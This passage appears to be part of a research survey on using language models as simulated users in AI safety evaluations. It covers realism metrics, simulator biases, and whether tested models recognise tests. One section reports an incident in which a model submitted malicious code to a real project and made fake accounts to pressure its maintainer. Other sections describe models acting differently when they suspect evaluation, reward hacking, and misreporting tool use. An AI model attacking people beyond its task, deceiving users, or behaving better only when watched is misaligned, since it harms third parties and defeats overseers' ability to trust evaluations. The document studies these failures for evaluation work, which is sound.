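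| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

To turn each count into a score, Zhou and colleagues divide twice the smaller value by the sum of the two:

score = 100 × 2 × min(simulated, human) / (simulated + human)

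A count scores 100 when its value is identical for simulated users and people. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The score for each dimension, D1 to D4, is the average over its counts.

The User-Sim Index averages these four scores with two others. The first, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people across five bands of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. The second is the mean absolute error (MAE) between the simulator's ratings of a conversation and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

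User-Sim Index = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)] / 6

People compared with other people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. The gap was widest for communication style, where people scored 87.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1. The agent also completed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT family. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, and the small Claude 3 Haiku finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4. Evaluators therefore can't assume that switching to the latest model will make simulated users more lifelike.

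These differences can affect how many turns the agent needs to resolve a request. In one task in the transcripts, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, postcode and order number. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return took eight turns to sort out. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

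In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The human customer bluntly rejected it, then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent warned that a reservation was for a different trip, but the simulated customer apologised and told it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. An evaluation with a customer this agreeable doesn't test whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

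Simulators also rated the agent too generously. On the survey after each conversation, GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% of the scale for overall performance, although it was slightly harsher about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who asks the simulated nurse whether she felt listened to will probably get a more favorable answer than a real nurse would give.

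Zhou and colleagues describe the index as a summary, so a safety evaluator should look at its component scores. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for its reaction to errors, close to the human score of 93.5, but only 47.3 for style. The error-reaction score may itself be misleading, because the researchers counted words such as "unacceptable" or "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error. The scores also compare averages, so simulated customers who were each polite in 15% of messages would match a human population in which a few people are always polite and the rest never are.

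The index could understate the true gap. The participants were paid role-players, and a language model removed conversations with poor role-playing. If it removed some of the tersest and least cooperative people, those who remained resemble the simulators more than real customers would.

### Comparison with real conversations

Chatbot logs avoid the problem of role-playing because they come from people with their own tasks. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, another public collection, in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, including general health, mental health and nutrition. A language model summarised each user's task, and seven simulators then pursued the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

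One simulator was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each given either a generic persona ("a human user") or one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes.

The researchers' framework, realsim, compares the conversations of real and simulated users on eight dimensions: the user's intent in each message, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal details, apparent knowledge, length, linguistic complexity and writing errors. For feedback and personal details, it reports the total variation distance, which is 0 when real and simulated users fall into the same categories in the same proportions and 100 when they share no categories.

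| User | Words per conversation | Writing error rate | Distance from real users: feedback | Distance from real users: personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 524 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
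| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored persona | 412 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted models wrote two to 14 times as much as real people. They praised the chatbot more, tended to express joy, and more often mentioned their relationships, past activities and plans. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona made writing errors at almost the human rate but wrote more than four times as many words, so a few typos are poor evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person.

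Tailored personas made self-disclosure less realistic for all three models, probably because a model given a biography tends to recite it. Adding detail to the nurse's persona to make her more lifelike may instead make her tell the chatbot more about herself than a real nurse would.

UserLM was closest to real users on feedback and personal details, but it had some advantages. Its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied many of the test conversations, and the software rejected any message longer than 25 words, which partly explains why its messages were short.

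The 1,000 conversations also leave out people who gave up after one bad reply, and they come only from the part of WildChat that excludes toxic conversations. They are therefore a better standard for ordinary requests than for the conversations that worry safety evaluators most. On health topics, the simulators matched real users' apparent knowledge poorly. Real users had more specific knowledge, and more specific gaps in knowledge, about their health.

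### Objecting at the wrong moment

A simulator could object to the chatbot as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulator received each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one.

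Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the chatbot's challenges and 8.2% of its endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back at the same rate, 27.1%, after both. Its objections depended much more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged to be incorrect, Luna objected in 58% of cases and real users in 12%.

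When a simulated user objects to a chatbot's endorsement of the user's view, it is often arguing against the position it is supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user believed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, the simulated user, explained what was wrong with it.

Simulated users who correct a chatbot's mistakes could hide the failures that an evaluation of delusions or false health beliefs is meant to detect. Suppose a nurse believes that doubling her dose is harmless, and the chatbot agrees. A simulated nurse might then point out the danger and correct the chatbot, whereas a real one might take the double dose.

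Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but they objected far too often overall, after 50% and 43% of challenges respectively.

The size of Luna's gap is uncertain. Some of its messages restated the request ("I meant ...") instead of openly disagreeing, and counting a plausible share of these as pushback would reduce the gap from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8. With one alternative judge, there was almost no gap.

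### How strongly failures depend on conduct

Without special instructions, the chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* loosened their limits when a teenager pushed back. More than 80% of them got worse, and limits on medication and substance misuse weakened about as much as limits on diagnosis.

Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, varied how simulated patients communicate while trying to keep their medical facts fixed. They defined six barriers from research on clinical communication:

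- poor memory for symptoms and dates
- limited health literacy
- anxiety
- a rambling style
- reluctance to reveal stigmatised behaviour
- fixed beliefs from reading about symptoms online

Each barrier has five levels, from none to extreme. At level 2, a patient with limited health literacy calls diabetes "sugar". At level 3, a patient who is ashamed of drinking denies it until the doctor asks with some empathy.

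A model that plays a confused patient may also invent symptoms, which would make the diagnosis harder for reasons other than the patient's confusion. The software therefore splits each draft message into separate medical claims, searches a database of medical terms for each one, and checks the results against the patient's record. If the record doesn't support a claim, the model has to rewrite the message. These checks reduced the rate of invented medical content from 24.2% to 6.7%.

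Seven open models then played the doctor for 300 patients. Qwen-2.5-72B diagnosed 84.5% of cases correctly with ideal patients, but 69.2% when every patient had two barriers at levels 1 to 3. Mistral-7B fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Across the seven models, accuracy dropped by 15 to 25 points and conversations became 34–55% longer. The gap between Qwen and Mistral grew from 26.5 points to 35.7, so the ideal patients had made these two models look more alike than they were.

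For Qwen, one barrier cost 9.7 points, two cost 15.3 and three cost 18.0, though the patients with three barriers seemed less realistic.

These figures measure the effect of a patient's behavior but not how common that behavior is. Mansouri and colleagues chose the severity levels themselves and gave every patient two barriers. If only a third of real patients communicated this way and the rest were ideal, Qwen's accuracy would be about 79%. Another limitation is that the difficult patients are language models. A physician and a nurse used a rubric to rate their realism at 4.05 out of 5, but did not compare their messages with those of real patients.

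Some unrealistic behavior by simulated users prevents a type of mistake from appearing at all. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models playing psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total scores. On a standard depression questionnaire, simulated patients with moderately severe to severe scores reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time. Only about half of real people with the same totals reported every symptom.

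If the simulated patients have every symptom, an AI system that interviews them never has to recognise that a symptom is absent. The models also exaggerated mild illness. Those instructed to be mildly depressed had a median score of 12, although the mild range ends at 9. A chatbot that overlooks mild depression could pass a test that includes no mildly depressed patients.

### The same persona with a different prompt

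The evaluator's wording can change the simulated user almost as much as the choice of model. In the realsim comparison, a tailored persona more than tripled the number of words GPT-5.2 wrote. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested wording more systematically. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, rephrased the questions or rearranged the answer options, and repeated each version 25 times, in 167,400 simulated interviews.

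All nine models chose an answer more often when it moved from first to last in the list. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%. Larger models were generally more stable, but paraphrasing a question could still change their answers. The models are old, and choosing from a list is much simpler than writing a worried message, so the percentages don't carry over to conversations. An evaluator could still apply the method to conversations by running the same 50 personas with several paraphrases of the simulator's instructions. If the harm rate moved from 4% to 7%, the usual confidence interval would have left out an important source of error.

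Simulated users may not behave as their prompts intend, even when the instructions are clear. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read conversations in which language models played people at different levels of suicide risk. The clinicians' risk ratings matched the level in the prompt 71.6% of the time. In most conversations, their ratings of how openly the person disclosed the risk differed from the prompt, usually by one category. They rated the realism of the communication style at a median of 3 out of 5.

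Even that rating is hard to interpret. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the safety test used in that study, warns that clinicians may compare the messages with therapy sessions, although people usually write to chatbots much more directly than they talk in therapy.

### Why simulated users behave this way

One likely cause is that developers train most of these models to be assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that prompted simulators inherit flattery and a narrow range of expression from this training, and that base models, which have only learned to continue text, may imitate people better. Luna's tendency to correct its own character fits this explanation, since checking facts is part of an assistant's job.

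A simulated user usually receives its whole goal before the conversation starts, and may also reveal too much of it at once. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that real users conveyed 56% of their goal in the first message, compared with 70–77% for assistant models prompted to act as users. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service users, information overload was a reason for judging Gemini and Doubao models non-human in 78–87% of cases.

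People don't necessarily share everything they know. The tau-bench participants had their full instructions on the screen and still gave the agent one fact at a time. Writing a paragraph is much more work for a person than for a language model.

A simulated user has no stake in the outcome. It won't miss a flight, lose sleep or feel ashamed of what it has admitted. In Huang's data, real users left the conversation slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna left more often after an endorsement.

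The lack of a stake can't fully explain why simulated users differ from people, because people who are only acting still imitate injured students more closely than models do. *The Average Patient* includes students whom researchers told to fake an injury to get a reduction in tuition fees. On a questionnaire about trauma, they answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often.

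### Better instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulated user to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. However, expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The score for reacting to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

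*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated search users, who averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real searchers. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell real sessions from simulated ones, with a score of at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Examples didn't improve the timing of Luna's objections either. Huang had more success telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. This restored a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements, but Luna still objected to 52% of the challenges the judge considered wrong, barely fewer than before.

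Giving the model facts about a real person seems more promising than describing how people behave. In *The Average Patient*, giving simulated psychiatric patients real people's symptom profiles to put into words restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation in their interviews. The simulated patients also lacked some symptoms, so it was again possible to test how the assessment handled absent symptoms.

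### Models trained to be users

Developers can also train a model on users' messages instead of an assistant's replies. In early tests, one such model, UserLM, came closest to real users in the realsim comparison but scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below most general-purpose models. It did poorly at following the detailed instructions that tau-bench tasks give the customer, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

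Gul and colleagues tried to build a simulated user that behaves naturally and stays on task. They trained a small Llama model on user messages from WildChat, then had it hold conversations and rewarded it for conveying every part of its goal, ending at the right time, and fooling a detector that tried to distinguish its messages from real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the model would otherwise learn a few tricks that always fooled it.

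A conversation counted as valid if it met basic quality checks, conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. By this standard, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations.

That is a large improvement, but UserLM-2.0 struggled with complicated goals. The share of its conversations that were valid fell from 91% when it had one piece of information to convey to 13% when it had seven. The definition of "valid" is also loose, since only one detector has to classify a conversation as real. The strictest detector, which the researchers trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of only 9.4% of being real, compared with 96.4% for actual conversations.

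Safety evaluators have another reason to be cautious about UserLM-2.0, because its training data left out toxic conversations and its reinforcement training used conversations of no more than five user messages. It may have learned how people ask for help with a cover letter without learning how someone writes in the middle of a crisis. If the simulator never mentions the nurse's dose, the evaluation can't show how the chatbot would have responded to it.

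Other projects try to teach the model why users write what they do. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's beliefs and emotions before writing a response, and *MIMESIS* (2026) adds real users' explanations of their messages. This could help with mistimed objections, which a more natural writing style wouldn't fix. In its developers' study with 111 participants, HumanLM scored best for similarity to real responses. But a version trained to express opinions came last on the User-Sim Index, with a score of 46.9, so success at one kind of imitation may not transfer to another.

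Researchers also disagree about how to reward realism. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether a response could have come from a particular user, and their simulator outperformed the alternatives in human and automated evaluations. Gul and colleagues found that using a language-model judge to reward naturalness made conversations easier to detect as simulated than not rewarding naturalness. The two groups used different tasks and measures, and the first gave its judge the user's history, which may explain the conflict.

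### Which way the bias runs

For many safety failures, cooperative simulated users will make the tested model look safer than it is, as the compliant teenagers in *SAFE-Teen* and the ideal patients in VeriSim did.

Simulated users who disclose too much also usually make a chatbot look safer than it is. If a simulated nurse says in her first message that she has been drinking and feels hopeless, the chatbot can easily recognize the danger. A real person might only ask whether two pills would be enough to sleep through the weekend.

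However, over-disclosure can also raise the measured failure rate, because some mistakes are possible only after a topic has come up. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed to respond properly to self-harm in close to 75% of the conversations where it came up. If simulated teenagers mention self-harm more often than real ones do, the evaluation will contain more of these failures, even if each disclosure is unusually easy to recognise.

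Simulated users seldom give up, which can inflate the share of conversations with a harmful reply. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, a real user who leaves after four turns has a 3.9% chance of seeing one, while a simulated user who stays for ten has a 9.6% chance. Simulators that object more often than people do can also exaggerate how often a model gives in to pressure.

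The direction of the error therefore depends on the type of failure. An evaluation with polite, talkative simulated users probably underestimates how often a chatbot misses hidden risk or gives in to an insistent person. It may overestimate how often failures occur that require a long conversation or an explicit disclosure. We can't treat the illustrative 4% as a minimum or a maximum unless we know which kinds of failure it includes.

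An evaluator can test how much unrealistic disclosure matters by running the 50 personas through the same scenarios twice. The personas would be scripted to reveal the important facts immediately in one run and only when the chatbot asks in the other. If the harm rate hardly changes, unrealistic disclosure is a minor problem for this chatbot. If the rate doubles, the evaluator needs to find out from real conversations how often people volunteer those facts.

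## When the tested model can tell that the user is simulated

The formula for measurement bias assumes that the tested model treats real and simulated users alike whenever they behave alike, but the model may treat them differently. Long, polite messages that explain everything at once can signal that a conversation is artificial. If the model then replies more carefully or less carefully than it would to a real user, the evaluation records behaviour that real users never encounter.

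Survey researchers know two versions of this problem. One is the mode effect, in which people's answers change with how they are asked. For example, people admit to more drug use on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer. The other is that people behave differently when they are watched. Hospital staff, for example, clean their hands more often in front of an inspector.

A tested model may reply more cautiously to formal messages simply because of their style, with no sign that it has recognised a test, just as survey mode effects can occur without respondents noticing anything. Hospital staff may get used to an inspector, but a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh, so an evaluator can't wait for the effect to wear off.

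### When recognition biases a result

Recognition distorts a harm rate only if the tested model detects the test, detection changes its replies, and real users don't meet the same change:

recognition bias = (share of test conversations recognised × effect on harm rate) − (share of real conversations mistaken for tests × effect on harm rate)

Suppose the chatbot in the illustrative evaluation suspects a test in 40% of the 1,000 conversations. It gives a harmful reply in 1% of those and 6% of the rest, which produces the reported 4%. If suspicion alone explains the difference, and the chatbot never suspects a test when talking to real users, the true rate of harmful replies to real users is 6%.

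Suspicion could also make the chatbot careless, because a simulated user can't be hurt. If it gave harmful replies in 7% of the conversations where it was suspicious and 2% of the rest, the measured rate would again be 4%, but the true rate would be 2% if real users never aroused suspicion. If real users aroused suspicion just as often and with the same effect, 4% would be correct in both cases.

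### How well models recognise tests

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied whether GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, can recognize evaluations. A separate copy of the model read transcripts of GPT-5.2's conversations with ChatGPT users and its attempts at six sets of tests, and classified each as ordinary use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits) or about how someone might grade or monitor it.

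| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment evaluation | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
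| Competition mathematics | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model recognised nearly every test, often from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the chatbot informally or looking for help with schoolwork.

A chat about sleeping pills has no such obvious marks, so the 99% figure doesn't carry over to simulated users. An evaluator could measure the equivalent figure by mixing simulated transcripts with real ones and asking the tested model to label each one. The share of real conversations it mislabels matters as much as the share of simulated ones it identifies, since a model could identify every simulated conversation by labeling all of them as simulated.

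In a case closer to a simulated-user evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test because of how the user behaved. According to Fortune (2025), it told its tester, "This isn't how people actually change their minds," then said it thought it was being tested. Such remarks appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange.

Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested gives very different results from asking it directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in hacking scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it named alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The question implied there had been an evaluation, so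 45% probably overstates spontaneous recognition. The 2% may understate it, because a model needn't write down everything that affects its behaviour.

### Realism scores for automated audits

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this kind of testing. One model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls, such as a file search. To measure how realistic the audits are, researchers show a judge model one audit transcript and one from real use and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so a rate of 50% means the judge can't tell the two apart.

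Anthropic reports that giving the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. Recognising that the user is simulated may have little effect on hacking. However, the win rate was still well below 50%, so the tested model may have recognised most of the audits before and after the change.

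Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks the auditor's behaviour for realism at each turn. Anthropic expected this to also reduce cases where the model recognises the simulation without saying so, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The filter in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is off by default and requires a score of at least 0.6 when switched on. Evaluators who use the tool should therefore report the setting. Even a strict filter could pass a conversation in which every message is plausible but the user changes their mind in a way no real person would.

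A tested model may be able to tell that a user is simulated even when people rate the user's messages as realistic. The doctors who found SIM-VAIL's simulated messages realistic judged whether a patient might write them, but a model may notice patterns that doctors overlook, such as the same phrasing in every message.

### What stated awareness reveals about behaviour

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The size of the effect is hard to measure, because an odd scenario may make the model suspicious and also change its behaviour for other reasons. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI uses a monitor to rate, from 0 to 100, how badly the model's reasoning about grading undermined each result, but says the rating depends on interpreting that reasoning and isn't a causal measure. An experiment that changes what the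 model knows provides better evidence of the effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran such an experiment after one of its tests went wrong. In that test, in July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

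Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested the innocent explanation that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. In its first report, UK AISI couldn't say to what extent the model believed the scenario was fictional.

To test this explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task from just before the malicious submission, using another model to imitate the internet. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work, with misleading words such as "persona" removed. They then added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added pieces to 16, and separately asked the model about its situation.

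After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5's output described an attack as harmful and outside its task more often than not. Its behaviour didn't change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25, so a prohibition in the summary affected the model's behaviour much more than information about the victim did.

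These results count against the innocent explanation without ruling it out. The replay was also a simulation, and Mythos 5 may not have accepted the summary's description of the maintainer. The size of the mismatch between the models' words and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch.

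The models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached that conclusion more often as the task went on, without new evidence for it.

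Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. If so, the model may say the target is simulated because it is already committed to the attack, rather than the other way around. Discarding every failure with such a remark would remove some of the most important evidence, which the researchers recommend keeping.

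### Newer models and the direction of the bias

The institute also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, so their lower rates could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

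Mythos 5 voiced suspicion in only 2% of runs, so this can't have lowered its measured attack rate much. Even if suspicion had prevented an attack in every one of those runs, the attack rate in the other runs would have been only about 61%. For the newer models, an evaluator could look only at the runs without voiced suspicion, but those may be easier or more ordinary scenarios, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

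OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may instead have been more reckless than it would be on the real internet, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and these attacks still broke the limits of the task.

The type of test also affects comparisons between models. In these scenarios, Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked in 7% of runs. Yet when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The tests cover different behaviour in different settings, so both results could be right, but a developer who saw only one could easily misjudge which model is safer.

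Models can also suspect a simulation during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model voiced awareness of being in a simulation during internal use. That is far below Astra's 89%, so suspicion in real use would offset very little of any bias that suspicion causes in evaluations.

### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many artificial cues by keeping a real user's words. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They select a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and delete everything after it. The model awaiting release writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as rarely in these conversations as in ordinary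 use.

The method also produces forecasts that researchers can check by applying the same graders to the model's real conversations once it is public. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases, and finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the real rates.

When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI ordinarily uses for testing, predicted it correctly in seven. The forecast rates were less exact, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. With an error of up to a factor of five, the true rate behind the illustrative 4% could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20%.

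The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay's software and ChatGPT's. Without those differences, the maximum error would have been about 2.5-fold, caused by changes in what users wrote.

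One baseline prediction was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Deployment simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight of 11 categories. The method is therefore less useful to a developer who expects little change than to one releasing a very different model.

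Researchers without access to private logs can replay public conversations instead. Estimates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, modestly better than chance. OpenAI calculates that even 100,000 conversations may miss failures rarer than about 0.003%.

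The match between forecast and real rates doesn't validate the graders, because a grader that overlooks a kind of harm will overlook it both before and after release. The replays also cover only the next reply. If a chatbot would approve a double dose at the third request, a replay could reveal this only if a real user had already asked the older model three times. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but a harm that develops over a long conversation could be an exception.

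Some of the most worrying conversations may also be missing. The researchers excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A person asking about an overdose may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat.

OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe risks, but it still uses simulated users to test conversations about mental health. In deliberately difficult conversations with these users, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies in 99.1% of its replies about mental health and 85.6% of those about self-harm. The company warns that error rates in these tests don't represent average use.

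Real conversations could also show how much the simulated user's writing affects the replies. The simulator would rewrite the user's last message in a sample of logged health conversations, keeping every fact but using its own style, and the chatbot would answer both versions. A difference in harm rates would measure the combined effect of the change in style and the chatbot's recognition that the user is simulated, even if the chatbot never mentioned a test. Rewriting only the last message would miss any recognition that builds up over several simulated messages, so the evaluator would also need to try rewriting all the user's earlier messages.

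## Lost, misread and misjudged conversations

A conversation counts towards a harm rate only if it runs to the end, the software can read it and the judge labels it. Suppose the evaluator in the illustrative example had launched 1,100 conversations, but 100 of them produced no transcript the judge could label. The evaluator would still report a rate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The 100 lost conversations are nonresponse, and any mistakes the judge makes in labelling the other 1,000 are processing error.

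### Why conversations go missing

Developers train most language models to avoid harmful or distressing text, and this training can stop a model from playing someone who is suicidal or wants to hurt people. Refusal rates vary widely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the simulated user refused the role in one of 90 conversations. In preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small red-teaming pilot, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Each refusal means the tested model faces one fewer attack, which makes it look more resistant than it is.

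Models sometimes refuse even harmless roles. *MIMESIS* describes a persuasion test in which the simulated user holds an opinion, hears an argument and reports whether it has changed its mind. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user on all 672 turns. One of the topics was whether expensive anti-ageing therapies should be available, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the identical prompt. The software replaced each refusal with a stock sentence about having trouble understanding the argument, then recorded no change of opinion. Every agent tested with Opus 5 therefore scored zero, which made the agents look unpersuasive. A safety evaluation with a similar fallback would count conversations lost to refusals as safe.

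Lost conversations distort the measured rate of harmful replies most when the loss depends on whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. For example, the model playing the night-shift nurse might drop the role and urge the nurse to call a pharmacist just after the chatbot approves a double dose. If the software then discards the conversation as broken, the evaluation doesn't count the harmful reply.

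Many conversations are lost for more ordinary reasons. The checklist in *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulated users, includes failures such as saying goodbye but omitting or misspelling the marker that ends the session, mixing ordinary text with software commands, and repeating the same sentence. Even these failures may affect some personas more than others. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated travellers, errors and length limits left one tested model, MiniMax M3, with 336 usable conversations out of 402. Of the 29 conversations in the main group that hit a limit, 24 involved the same persona, a careful planner.

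An evaluator can look for such patterns by comparing loss rates across personas, scenarios and tested models. *DischargeBench* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, compares failure rates by the simulated patient's personality, health literacy, education, recall of their medical history and type of illness. The researchers also checked whether a set of apparently complete conversations had ended properly.

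### Small losses in the wrong place

A low overall loss rate can hide a high one in a single condition. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* lost only about 1% of its answers, but a third of those came from DeepSeek answering as older adults under one of three prompt versions.

| Group of answers | Scheduled | Valid | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, older adults, France | 50 | 43 | 14% |
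| DeepSeek, older adults, Italy | 50 | 41 | 18% |
| DeepSeek, older adults, Poland | 50 | 44 | 12% |
| DeepSeek, older adults, Sweden | 50 | 42 | 16% |
| All other answers | 8,800 | 8,741 | 0.7% |

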